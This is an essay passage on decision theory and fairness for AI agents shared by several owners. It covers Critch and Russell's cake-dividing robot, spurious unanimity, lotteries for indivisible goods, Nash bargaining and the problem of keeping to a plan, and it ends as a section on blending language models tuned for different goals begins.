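In Critch and Russell's example, the robot can give Alice a whole cake, give it to Bob, or split it in half between them. Each owner's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

A fair coin toss for the whole cake gives each owner an expected utility of 15, while splitting gives each of them 20. This is a case in which the compromise beats the lottery, because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. But there is a policy that both owners like better still. If the cake is red, Alice gets all of it, and if it is green, Bob does. Alice expects

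0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and by his own beliefs Bob also expects 27. The colour does the job of the coin, except that each owner thinks the coin favours them.

The general result implies that some weights must select this policy, provided the designer applies them to whole policies before anyone sees the cake. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and splitting scores 20. The bet is the best policy for any weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. Between 9/11 and 18/19, the robot should give her all of a red cake but split a green one. Above 18/19, it should give her the cake whatever its colour.

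A problem arises if the robot sees the cake before applying its weights to the three ways of dividing it, as an agent with a weighted objective normally would. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*).

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | What the owners expect |
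|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | Alice 0, Bob 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or splits it, which tie | Alice at most 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 each |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or splits it, which tie | Bob at most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | Alice 30, Bob 0 |

The colour could make a difference only at the ties, where the robot might use it to choose between equally good divisions. Even then, Alice never gets more than half a cake at a weight of 1/3, and Bob never does at 2/3. In every row, at least one owner expects 20 or less, so no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

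If the owners shared one set of beliefs, it would not matter when the robot applied its weights, because a plan that is best in advance is still best after each observation. This no longer holds when their beliefs differ. Before the cake appears, Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance it will be red, while Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance, so a policy can favour Alice on red cakes while only slightly reducing what Bob expects to get. Once the cake appears, they agree on its colour, and the robot can take their earlier difference into account only if it has kept a record of it.

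### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell use an imaginary coin toss to work out what record the robot should keep. Suppose that, before the robot starts, the toss decides whether it will work in a world that behaves as Alice believes, with her utilities, or in one that behaves as Bob believes, with his. Alice's world has probability *w*₁, her weight, and Bob's has probability *w*₂, his weight. The robot does not see the result. Its expected utility is then the weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities, so a policy that is optimal in this set-up is also optimal for the weighted sum.

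The set-up is now an ordinary problem with one set of beliefs and one utility function. As the robot makes observations, Bayes' rule tells it how likely it is to be in Alice's world, and that probability takes the place of her weight. At each step, the robot should therefore choose the action that maximizes

*w*₁P₁(*o*) · E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*) · E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*],

where *o* is everything it has observed so far and *a* is the action. P₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations, considering what the robot had done, and E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] is her expected utility by her own beliefs, updated on the observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same for Bob. Each owner's weight thus grows or shrinks according to how well that owner predicted what the robot saw.

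If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights shift to a ratio of 9 to 1, because Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. Alice's share of the total is then 0.9, which is above the 2/3 at which the robot gives her everything. If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, so the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

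The algebra is the same as for a robot learning which owner's beliefs are right. But the robot is settling a bet that its owners in effect made when they agreed on the policy, not learning whose wishes matter more.

Small disagreements can add up to large bets. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, and Alice thinks each cake has a 60 percent chance of being red while Bob thinks 40 percent. On a single cake the bet isn't worthwhile, since each owner would expect 18 from it and 20 from splitting. But every red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and every green one divides it by 1.5. Once red cakes outnumber green ones by two, the ratio is 2.25, Alice has 69 percent of the total weight, and she gets the whole cake. Once they outnumber green ones by ten, she has 98 percent of the weight.

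The rule can favour an owner who is no better at forecasting than the other. If each colour in fact has a 50 percent chance, Alice and Bob are equally wrong, and the lead changes at random. After 100 days, the chance that the colours are level is about 8 percent. Otherwise one leads by at least two, so there is about a 92 percent chance that one owner gets the whole cake that day through luck alone.

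An owner who lost out in such a run would have a strong reason to try to change the policy. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the owners still honour the agreement after the robot has settled its bets.

### When agreement rests on disagreement

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but it looks much worse to anyone who uses a single probability of red to evaluate both their payoffs. If that probability is *q*, Alice's expected utility is 30*q* and Bob's is 30(1 − *q*), which add up to 30 whatever *q* is.

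| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total under any shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Split | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bet | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Reversed bet (Bob gets a red cake, Alice a green one) | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Under any shared belief, the bet is another lottery for the whole cake, and it is worse than splitting, as the fair coin is. It is worse whatever the cake's colour, because the total is 30 whether the cake is red or green. McCarthy describes this as an apparent pathology of following people's unanimous preferences when their beliefs differ, because everyone can prefer one option even though another is certain to turn out better.

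The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997, he imagines a poor country with an old way of life, where everyone wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Half the people expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and habits that will end the old ways, and they are eager for that to happen. The rest expect only a little more convenience and want the old ways to survive. Mongin argues that an international organization should not count this unanimity as a reason to build the bridge.

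Mongin criticizes the *Pareto principle*, according to which society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason for anything. The reasons lie in people's beliefs and values, and under spurious unanimity these conflict. The observer therefore has no grounds for adopting the shared preference, but isn't bound to oppose it. The argument doesn't require anyone to be irrational. In Mongin's formal example, two people disagree about which of two events is likelier and about which of two outcomes is better, and so they agree on which outcome to attach to which event. Alice and Bob are in this position when they both rank the bet above the reversed bet.

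Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate this with a duel between two gentlemen, who each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (about 83 percent), and each puts it at 85 percent or more. Both therefore prefer the duel, although one is certain to win and the other to die, for a total utility of −4.

Suppose that people differ in both beliefs and values, and that society, like each of its members, must base its preferences on one set of probabilities and one utility function. Mongin describes a theorem showing that, under some technical conditions, society can then satisfy the Pareto principle only if one person dictates its probabilities or its utilities. It cannot satisfy a stronger version of the principle at all. The theorem does not apply to Critch and Russell's robot, which violates a background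 assumption by valuing the same division of the cake differently depending on the colour, although neither of its owners does.

### Restricting the principle

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler still require society to have one set of beliefs, but they weaken the Pareto principle so that society must follow a unanimous judgement only when the options depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities.

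A rule about uncontroversial events can settle what society should believe about controversial ones. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50 percent likely. All members are indifferent between getting some outcome if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't, so society must be indifferent too, and must also consider the event 50 percent likely. The rest follows from the convexity of the set of probabilities that people can assign.

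If the robot weights its owners' beliefs equally, it assigns a 50 percent chance to the cake being red. The bet's average utility is then 15, compared with 20 for splitting the cake. Changing the weights would never make the robot choose the bet, because a robot with one set of beliefs and no interest in colour would treat red and green cakes alike.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A unanimous preference counts only if some single belief, whether or not anyone holds it, would justify the preference for everyone involved. They reason that tastes can't be wrong, so trade based on different tastes is fine, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The bet is better than splitting for Alice only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3.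 No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the test.

Averaging beliefs has its own weakness, which Mongin illustrates with an urn in which 10 percent of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Someone who drew white will answer 10 percent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10 percent, any average is also 10 percent. But the observer can work out from these answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

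Mongin uses the example against a restricted principle he had considered, under which agreement counts if people share the relevant beliefs as well as the relevant values. Two people may agree on a probability merely because each lacks what the other knows, a problem Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance". *Bayesian social aggregation* uses their term and raises the problem against the restriction of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler.

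Critch and Russell rule this out by assuming that the owners know each other's beliefs and, after taking them into account, still keep their own. In the urn example, two people who exchanged answers would both see that the number was even. But the assumption is demanding. Mongin mentions Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same probabilities can't disagree once each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows, and so on. Alice and Bob must therefore have started from different probabilities, so differences in their evidence about the cake can't fully explain their disagreement.

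Society might also hold a range of beliefs instead of settling on one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a line of work in which society holds a set of probabilities, each an average of individuals' probabilities. For the cake, the set could include any probability of red from 10 to 90 percent. Splitting has the higher total under every probability in the set, so a robot using it would not have to decide which owner was right.

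### Whether the owners may bet anyway

This doesn't show that Alice and Bob shouldn't have their bet. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler make the same point about the duel, claiming only that society can't cite the gentlemen's agreement as its reason for favouring one. Mongin also distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. A unanimous vote can make a choice legitimate even if the voters' reasons conflict. If the owners understand the bet and sign a contract for it, the robot's maker can treat the contract as binding without believing that the policy is good for them jointly.

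McCarthy links the choice to one's view of what ethics is for. Someone who thinks it is for coordinating people to achieve good outcomes will want one set of probabilities and split the cake. Someone who thinks it is a fair compromise between people with different beliefs and aims may put those people's autonomy first and accept the bet. For a shared robot, the case for the bet is stronger when the owners choose the policy themselves than when a developer chooses it for them. A developer who picks the bet because both users would like it is in the same position as the organization that builds the bridge.

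Critch and Russell have a more practical reason to take the owners' own expectations seriously. People who don't like a shared system may build separate ones, and rival nations might race to develop powerful military AI, with less time to make it safe. Suppose the cake stands for the benefits of such a system, and each nation is 80 percent confident of winning a race for all of it. Each then expects 24 from racing, so an offer to split, worth 20, will not persuade them to cooperate, while a bet worth 27 might. Under any single set of beliefs, the two nations' expected benefits total 30 from either the bet or the race, before subtracting any losses caused by racing. The bet is therefore better by the amount of those losses. Splitting would be better still, with a total of 40, but the nations would have to become less confident before they agreed to it.

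## One prize and two claimants: fairness as a reason to flip a coin

A robot with one cake for two owners can cut it in half, which both may prefer to a coin toss, but a donated kidney can't be divided. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case with one indivisible good to argue that Harsanyi's theorem leaves something out. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients who need a kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, but a weighted sum gives it no reason to.

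Call the patients Alice and Bob, and let the kidney be worth 1 to whoever gets it.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three policies tie if the weights are equal, and otherwise one of the first two scores highest. As usual, the lottery can't score higher than the best policy it chooses among. Diamond objects to the tie because the coin gives Bob a fair chance and simply choosing Alice doesn't.

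McCarthy shows why the tie is unavoidable. If the patients count equally, Alice getting the kidney is exactly as good as Bob getting it. Under the independence axiom, swapping one of these outcomes for the other inside a lottery doesn't change how good the lottery is. So a toss that Alice wins on heads and Bob wins on tails is exactly as good as a toss that Alice wins either way, which amounts to giving her the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson trace the conflict to the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however chance turns out. Any argument like Harsanyi's needs this principle.

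### What the coin is supposed to add

The intuition is old. *Randomization and Fairness* (Segal) cites a play by Euripides in which Clytemnestra learns that her husband means to sacrifice their daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail, and says that the Greeks should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality.

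The judge's second reason doesn't conflict with Harsanyi. If the people choosing are likely to favour their friends, requiring them to draw lots leads to better choices over many cases, and a weighted sum can count that benefit. Only the first reason implies that flipping a coin is better than choosing Alice without bias.

Harsanyi rejected the first reason. As Segal summarizes his reply, a lottery does not produce an equal allocation, because one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. This is true, but equal outcomes and equal chances are different things. McCarthy separates them with three lotteries, which combine Diamond's example with one by Roger Myerson:

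| Lottery | Heads (Alice, Bob) | Tails (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Rival luck | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Alice regardless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A weighted sum with equal weights ranks all three the same. Someone who wants equal outcomes will prefer shared luck to rival luck, although each person has the same prospects under both. Someone who wants equal chances will prefer rival luck to "Alice regardless", although both always end with one winner and one loser. The first person judges lotteries ex post and the second ex ante. Harsanyi's reply is a good answer to anyone who recommends the coin to equalize outcomes, but Diamond recommended it to equalize chances.

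Harsanyi also asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Chance has already decided who is healthy, talented or rich, so another draw seems to add nothing. Epstein and Segal partly agree. In one of their examples, the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If a standing rule drafts whoever has green eyes, then before birth each person had the same chance of being drafted, and the rule may replace a coin flip. They require only that some fair draw take place, whether natural or artificial.

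They then reverse the argument. If surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost, the state could respond to one person's kidney failure by picking a healthy person at random and forcing an exchange. A weighted sum scores this policy the same as leaving the patient ill, since one person ends up with failed kidneys either way. Under Epstein and Segal's theory, the forced exchange can rank as worse, because chance has already decided fairly who falls ill and that result now counts. But the theory doesn't specify when the relevant lottery began, so a hospital still has to decide whether Alice's and Bob's earlier luck gives either of them a stronger claim. The case for flipping a coin depends on that decision.

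### Putting the procedure into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome suggested a way to keep the independence axiom and still recommend flipping the coin. If the draw matters, a description of the outcome should mention it. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from losing because a doctor chose Alice, just as earning money is a different outcome from stealing it. Suppose losing without a draw is 0.1 worse for Bob than losing a fair one. In an ordinary sum, choosing Alice now scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and flipping the coin scores 1, so flipping the coin is better.

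This doesn't break the rule that a lottery can't score higher than its best possible outcome. Under the new description, the coin flip is a lottery between "Alice, after a draw" and "Bob, after a draw", rather than between "Alice, without a draw" and "Bob, without a draw". It scores exactly the same as each of its two possible outcomes.

Bradley and Stefánsson see a core of truth in this reply, but they think it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Redescribing them would also make the score harder to write. An artificial agent's reward would have to depend on how the agent chose the winner as well as on who won, so the agent would need a record of the draw, much as the patrol robot needed a record of its time in each region.

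Bradley and Stefánsson also explore whether flipping a coin could be better because the patients themselves value the chance. If a half chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient instead of 0.5, adding their values gives 1.2 for the coin flip, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright. Standard expected utility theory rules this out, since it values a half chance at exactly half as much as the kidney. They find that the most commonly defended alternatives allow it only under rather special assumptions about how people's attitudes to risk relate to the planner's attitude to inequality. They favour a theory in which people can care about chances directly.

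### A welfare function that ranks the coin first

Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes and the patients alone and change how society combines the patients' expected utilities. Individuals still satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society still prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. In place of the independence axiom, society satisfies two other conditions:

- *Mixture symmetry*: if two options are equally good, it doesn't matter which of them gets the larger probability in a lottery. A draw that favours Alice by two to one is as good as a draw that favours Bob by two to one.
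- *Randomization preference*: if two options are equally good for society, but some people prefer one and some prefer the other, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

Together with a technical continuity condition, these hold exactly when society maximizes a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each person's utility and scores the midpoint of two equally good combinations above both of them. For two people who count equally, Epstein and Segal's main example is

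*W* = *s*(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) + 2*u*₁*u*₂,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities and *s* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If *s* were 1, the formula would be (*u*₁ + *u*₂)², which ranks policies exactly as the sum does. Lower values of *s* put more emphasis on balance. The formula is equivalent to taking the square of the average utility and subtracting a penalty for the spread between people.

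| Policy | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 (same ranking as the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Alice | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alice with probability 0.7, otherwise Bob | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under this rule, fairness can lower the expected total when the claims are not quite equal. Suppose the kidney is worth 1.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Maximizing the sum gives it to Alice. With *s* = 0.5, the best policy is a draw that she wins with probability 0.59, which lowers the expected total from 1.2 to about 1.12. She gets the kidney outright only if it is worth at least twice as much to her as to Bob. Someone who wants a coin only to break exact ties will find this too much randomization, and can keep the sum and add a rule for ties without lowering the expected total.

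### The loser asks for another flip

Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Alice wins. It can now give her the kidney or toss again. Before the toss, it preferred tossing to giving her the kidney. If it still has that preference, it will keep tossing and never give the kidney to anyone.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina answered this objection with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Before the toss, Benjamin has her confirm in writing that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail. He loses, shows her the note and demands another toss. Machina thinks any mother would tell him that he has had his chance.

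She would also be right by her own standard, because tossing again whenever Benjamin loses the first toss would give him the treat with probability 3/4, which is not the fair draw she wanted. Epstein and Segal build this into their theory by judging each later choice as part of the whole plan, including the branches that chance has ruled out. The first toss therefore changes what each person can fairly claim. With *s* = 0.5, tossing once and keeping to the result scores 0.75, while giving Bob a second toss if he loses the first scores 0.69.

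The alternative is to judge every choice as if the past had not happened. Economists call this *consequentialism*, in a narrower sense than the word has in ethics. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's diagnosis that critics of preferences like the mother's assume consequentialism without defending it. Consequentialism is a version of the axiom the mother rejects, applied to sequences of choices, so someone who thinks a lost chance still matters has no reason to accept it.

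### Two machines that want to merge

Fairness isn't the only reason to flip a coin. Two parties who care nothing for each other may need a coin flip to reach an agreement. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example in which one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or share the universe equally.

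They could avoid the war by handing everything they own to a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. Suppose the new AI would succeed at making enough paperclips with probability 0.9 and enough staples with probability 0.8. Trying for both is pointless, so it makes paperclips because they are the likelier success, and the staple maker gets nothing. A tiny difference between the probabilities would have the same effect. If the staple maker knows this in advance and has, say, a 30 percent chance of winning a war, it will refuse to merge.

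Changing the weights doesn't help, because the new AI would still pursue only one of the goals, except at the single weight where every lottery between the two scores the same.

A coin toss that both AIs trust, held before the merger, solves the problem. They then build an AI with the winner's goal, so the paperclip maker succeeds with probability 0.45 and the staple maker with probability 0.4. If each would win a war with probability 0.3, both prefer the toss. Their expected utilities add up to only 0.85, compared with 0.9 for making paperclips outright, so anyone who judged by an equally weighted sum would consider the toss a mistake. But the staple maker won't agree to making paperclips outright.

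The toss need not be fair. If the paperclip maker would win a war with probability 0.5 and the staple maker with probability 0.2, a fair toss gives the paperclip maker only 0.45, so it will prefer to fight. Both sides gain if the paperclip maker wins the draw with a probability between about 0.56 and 0.75. Such a draw is acceptable because it reflects the two sides' bargaining power, not because they have equal claims.

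The AIs may not need a coin flip if they merge before anyone knows which goal is easier, because their uncertainty serves the same purpose. As long as each expects an even chance of having the easier goal, both can accept a merged AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities.

After the toss, the new AI has a single goal and maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way, with no other party inside it to ask for another flip. The difficulty is making sure that the loser can't back out. Segal attributes a similar worry to Harsanyi, who pointed out that nobody is forced to accept the result of a coin toss. Before the toss, the two AIs would have to give control of their resources to a process that neither can interrupt.

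### Multiplying instead of adding

A shared agent can also arrive at a lottery by itself if it multiplies expected utilities instead of adding them. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays, develops this idea. Let *w* be Alice's weight and 1 − *w* Bob's, and choose each person's scale so that utilities are never negative. The agent then maximizes

*G* = E[*u*₁]ʷ · E[*u*₂]¹⁻ʷ,

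which is a weighted geometric mean of the two expected utilities. With equal weights, it is the square root of their product.

In the kidney case, giving the kidney to Alice scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does giving it to Bob. A fair coin scores √(½ × ½) = 0.5. The coin flip scores higher than either certain outcome, which is impossible with a weighted sum. For a single prize, the best lottery gives each person a probability of winning equal to their weight, so if Alice's weight is 2/3, she gets the kidney with probability 2/3. Maximizing the same score divides a sum of money in proportion to the weights if each person's utility is proportional to the money they get.

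As with the Gini fairness score, the lottery scores higher only ex ante. If the agent multiplied within each outcome and then averaged, the coin flip would also score 0, because one claimant gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

With equal weights, Garrabrant's rule is *Nash bargaining*, after the mathematician John Nash. The parties start from what each would get without a deal and choose the policy that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. For the two AIs with war chances of 0.5 and 0.2, the rule maximizes

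(0.9*p* − 0.5) · (0.8(1 − *p*) − 0.2),

where *p* is the probability that the draw favours paperclips. The best *p* is about 0.65, halfway between the limits that the two sides would accept.

A large practical advantage of multiplying utilities is that nobody has to decide how Alice's units compare with Bob's. That decision mattered in the previous section, where changing Alice's units changed who got the cake. If we multiply her utilities by ten here, every policy's score rises tenfold and the ranking stays the same. Garrabrant points out that the two main alternatives depend on such comparisons. A sum of utilities gives nearly everything to someone whose numbers are enormous, and a rule that raises the lowest utility gives nearly everything to someone whose numbers are tiny. He also shows that people's utilities can always be scaled so that all three rules can agree. In the kidney case,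 this means counting the prize as 2 for each patient. The coin then gives each an expected utility of 1, which is the highest possible minimum, and the sum is 2 under every policy.

A rule that ignores units can't take account of how much more one person would benefit. If the kidney would give Alice fifty more years and Bob one more week, maximizing the product still means flipping a fair coin. Epstein and Segal's formula gives the same result when *s* is 0, since only the product is left. At higher values of *s*, a person who would benefit much more can get the kidney outright, but then someone has to compare Alice's benefit with Bob's, which multiplying was meant to avoid.

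The rule is also very sensitive to where each scale starts. Suppose we set Alice's utility at 1 without the kidney and 2 with it, and leave Bob's at 0 and 1. If she gets it with probability *p*, the product is (1 + *p*)(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0, so Bob gets the kidney for certain. In bargaining, the starting point is what each side would get without a deal, but in a question of fairness somebody has to choose it, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of weights in a sum.

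If Bob can't benefit under any available policy, every policy scores 0 and the agent has no reason to help Alice. Garrabrant assumes that some policy gives everyone a positive utility, and Epstein and Segal set their scales so that all utilities are positive.

### A couple chooses a city

Garrabrant admits that his rule violates the independence axiom, and defends the violation with a story about a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will soon get a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because the agreement already favors Bob in the more likely case.

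The following utilities fit the story. Alice values Atlanta at 3, and Boston and California at 2 each. Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 4 and California at 10.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

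Boston is better than Atlanta, but an 80 percent chance of California with a 20 percent chance of Atlanta is better than an 80 percent chance of California with a 20 percent chance of Boston. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

A critic will say that the couple are easy to exploit. Suppose the offer falls through, so they are due to move to Atlanta, and somebody offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. They rank Boston higher when only those two cities are available, so they should pay, though they could have had the same result for free by planning on Boston from the start. Garrabrant replies that they won't pay, because they chose one plan for all the cases together. Bob's prospects in California were part of the reason for choosing Atlanta in this case, and that reason still holds after they learn that California is out of reach.

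The couple can carry out the whole plan by maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights. Near the chosen plan, a small increase in Alice's expected utility raises the product by 8.2 times that increase, and a small increase in Bob's raises it by 2.2 times. With those numbers as weights, Atlanta scores 8.2 × 3 + 2.2 × 1 = 26.8 and Boston scores 8.2 × 2 + 2.2 × 4 = 25.2. They go to Atlanta, and if the offer comes, they use the same weights and move to California. They never pay the penny. They need the product only to set the weights, which depend on all the options they had at the time. If Atlanta and Boston had been the only options, the weights would have been 4 for Alice and 2 for Bob, and Boston would have scored higher.

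This solution doesn't work for the kidney. The same calculation gives equal weights, so every lottery gets the same score, and maximizing the weighted sum allows a coin flip but never requires one.

The couple may still disagree about when to decide. If they wait for news of the offer and then apply the rule, they choose Boston when the offer fails, and Bob's expected utility is 8.8 instead of 8.2. He would therefore rather wait, while Alice would rather plan ahead. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that such conflicts are hard to avoid. Suppose a group never passes up a chance to make someone better off at no one's expense, and its choices satisfy a linearity condition, which here means that everyone's expected utility is the same whether the group decides early or late. Then the group must maximize a weighted sum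 of utilities. A weaker condition requires only that nobody lose by deciding early. If the group's choice also never depends on options it wouldn't have picked, it must either maximize a weighted sum or equalize utilities. Nash bargaining does neither, so in some cases, like Bob's, someone loses by planning ahead.

### Paying the loser

The couple could also go to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice. Suppose he can give up 2 units of utility to raise hers by 2, perhaps by paying for something she wants. If California falls through, Boston with this payment gives Alice 4 and Bob 2, compared with 3 and 1 in Atlanta. Over the whole plan, Alice expects 2.4 and Bob 8.4, so both do better than under the plan that ends in Atlanta.

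In general, if people can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should choose the option with the largest total utility and then share it through transfers. Garrabrant accepts this, and says he picked a decision as large as a permanent move so that full compensation would not be obviously possible.

Payments can also replace the coin. If Alice and Bob each value a theatre ticket at $100, Alice can take it and pay Bob $50. Each then gains $50 for certain, which anyone who dislikes risk will prefer to an even chance of $100. Money makes the prize divisible, like the cake. Payment fails when money can't make up for the loss, as with the kidney, or when the loser gains nothing from a partial success, as with the staple maker offered 40 percent of the universe. A lottery is most useful in these cases, where the parties can neither divide the prize nor compensate the loser.

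### Plans that everyone expects to be worse

Failing to keep to a plan can do more serious damage than the nuisance of a request for another flip. Epstein and Segal give an example in which two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. The first unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and a second is worth 1 more. Society maximizes the product of their expected utilities.

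| Plan | Winner of the toss for health | Loser | Each expects before the toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of money each | 12 | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| Both units of money to the loser | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 42.25 |

Before the toss, both people expect to do better under the first plan. But if society tosses the coin and then applies the same product to what is left, it compares 12 × 2 = 24 with 10 × 3 = 30 and gives the loser all the money. It ends up following the second plan because it tries to be fair both before and after the toss.

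Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that a family of rules has this fault. *Prioritarianism* is the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. The ex ante version works out each person's expected well-being, applies a function that flattens out as well-being rises, and adds up the results. In his example, a fair coin selects Alice or Bob, and society then gives either 100 to both people or 140 to the selected person and 64 to the other. With the square root as the function, the equal option scores √100 + √100 = 20 and the unequal one scores √140 + √64 ≈ 19.8, so society chooses the equal option whichever person is selected, and each person expects 100. If society had always chosen the unequal option, each would have expected 102.

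The ex post version, which applies the function to final outcomes and then averages, does no better. Even in a single choice, it can rank a gamble that everyone would like below a certain outcome. If Alice is the only person affected, it ranks a certain 100 above an even chance of 140 or 64, although she expects 102 from the gamble. A sum of well-being avoids both problems, since 204 is more than 200 both before and after the toss. This favours weighted sums regardless of one's view about fairness.

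Defenders of the coin can answer that society should choose the best plan at the start and keep to it. In Epstein and Segal's example, this means recalculating the winner's and the loser's weights after the toss to reflect the chance each has already had. With those weights, giving each person one unit of money scores 172 and giving the loser both units scores 156, so society keeps to its plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports this kind of answer. If people value a fair prospect in its own right, their behavior over a sequence of choices can't show that they are irrational.

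Gustafsson thinks that keeping to the plan raises its own problems. He asks which moment counts as the start. If each person begins from their own first choice, two people who act in turn can still bring about the plan that is worse for both. If everyone begins from the start of the universe, applying the rule requires knowing how well off people could expect to be before it was settled that they would exist. In his own example, keeping to the better plan also means knowingly raising one person from 100 to 140 while the other drops from 100 to 64, which is hard to reconcile with giving priority to the worse off.

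The first two problems matter more for a complete moral theory than for a shared agent. The day a robot's owners agree on a policy is a natural starting point. Choosing a starting point becomes difficult again if someone joins later, because the newcomer had no chance in the earlier draws and has no obvious reason to accept their results.

The third problem remains. McCarthy, writing about moral rules in general, doubts that a commitment can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, and cites Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. You keep the money whether or not you drink. You have reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking, and many philosophers conclude that you shouldn't. Similarly, a planner may have had good reason to promise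 to toss only once, but this alone doesn't show that the promise still binds when the planner would rather toss again.

The puzzle is much less troubling if fairness itself gives a reason to respect the result. Benjamin's mother has a reason to follow through and give Abigail the treat, because both children had an equal chance and taking it back would wrong Abigail. In Gustafsson's case, however, the coin only settles which person the planner could favour, and the planner might reasonably regret the plan when the time comes.

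A policy lottery avoids some of this because an agent that only carries out the policy it drew never reconsiders the draw. An agent that plans again at each step, using a score that rewards equal chances, will toss again unless it records the first toss and includes it in the score.

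## Combining language models tuned for different goals

A developer may already have one language model tuned to be helpful and another tuned to be harmless. Choosing one by coin toss at the start of each conversation is a policy lottery. The developer can instead blend the two into a single model. With the usual tuning method, one kind of blend is exactly the model that training on a weighted sum of the two goals should produce.

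### Tuning with a penalty for drift

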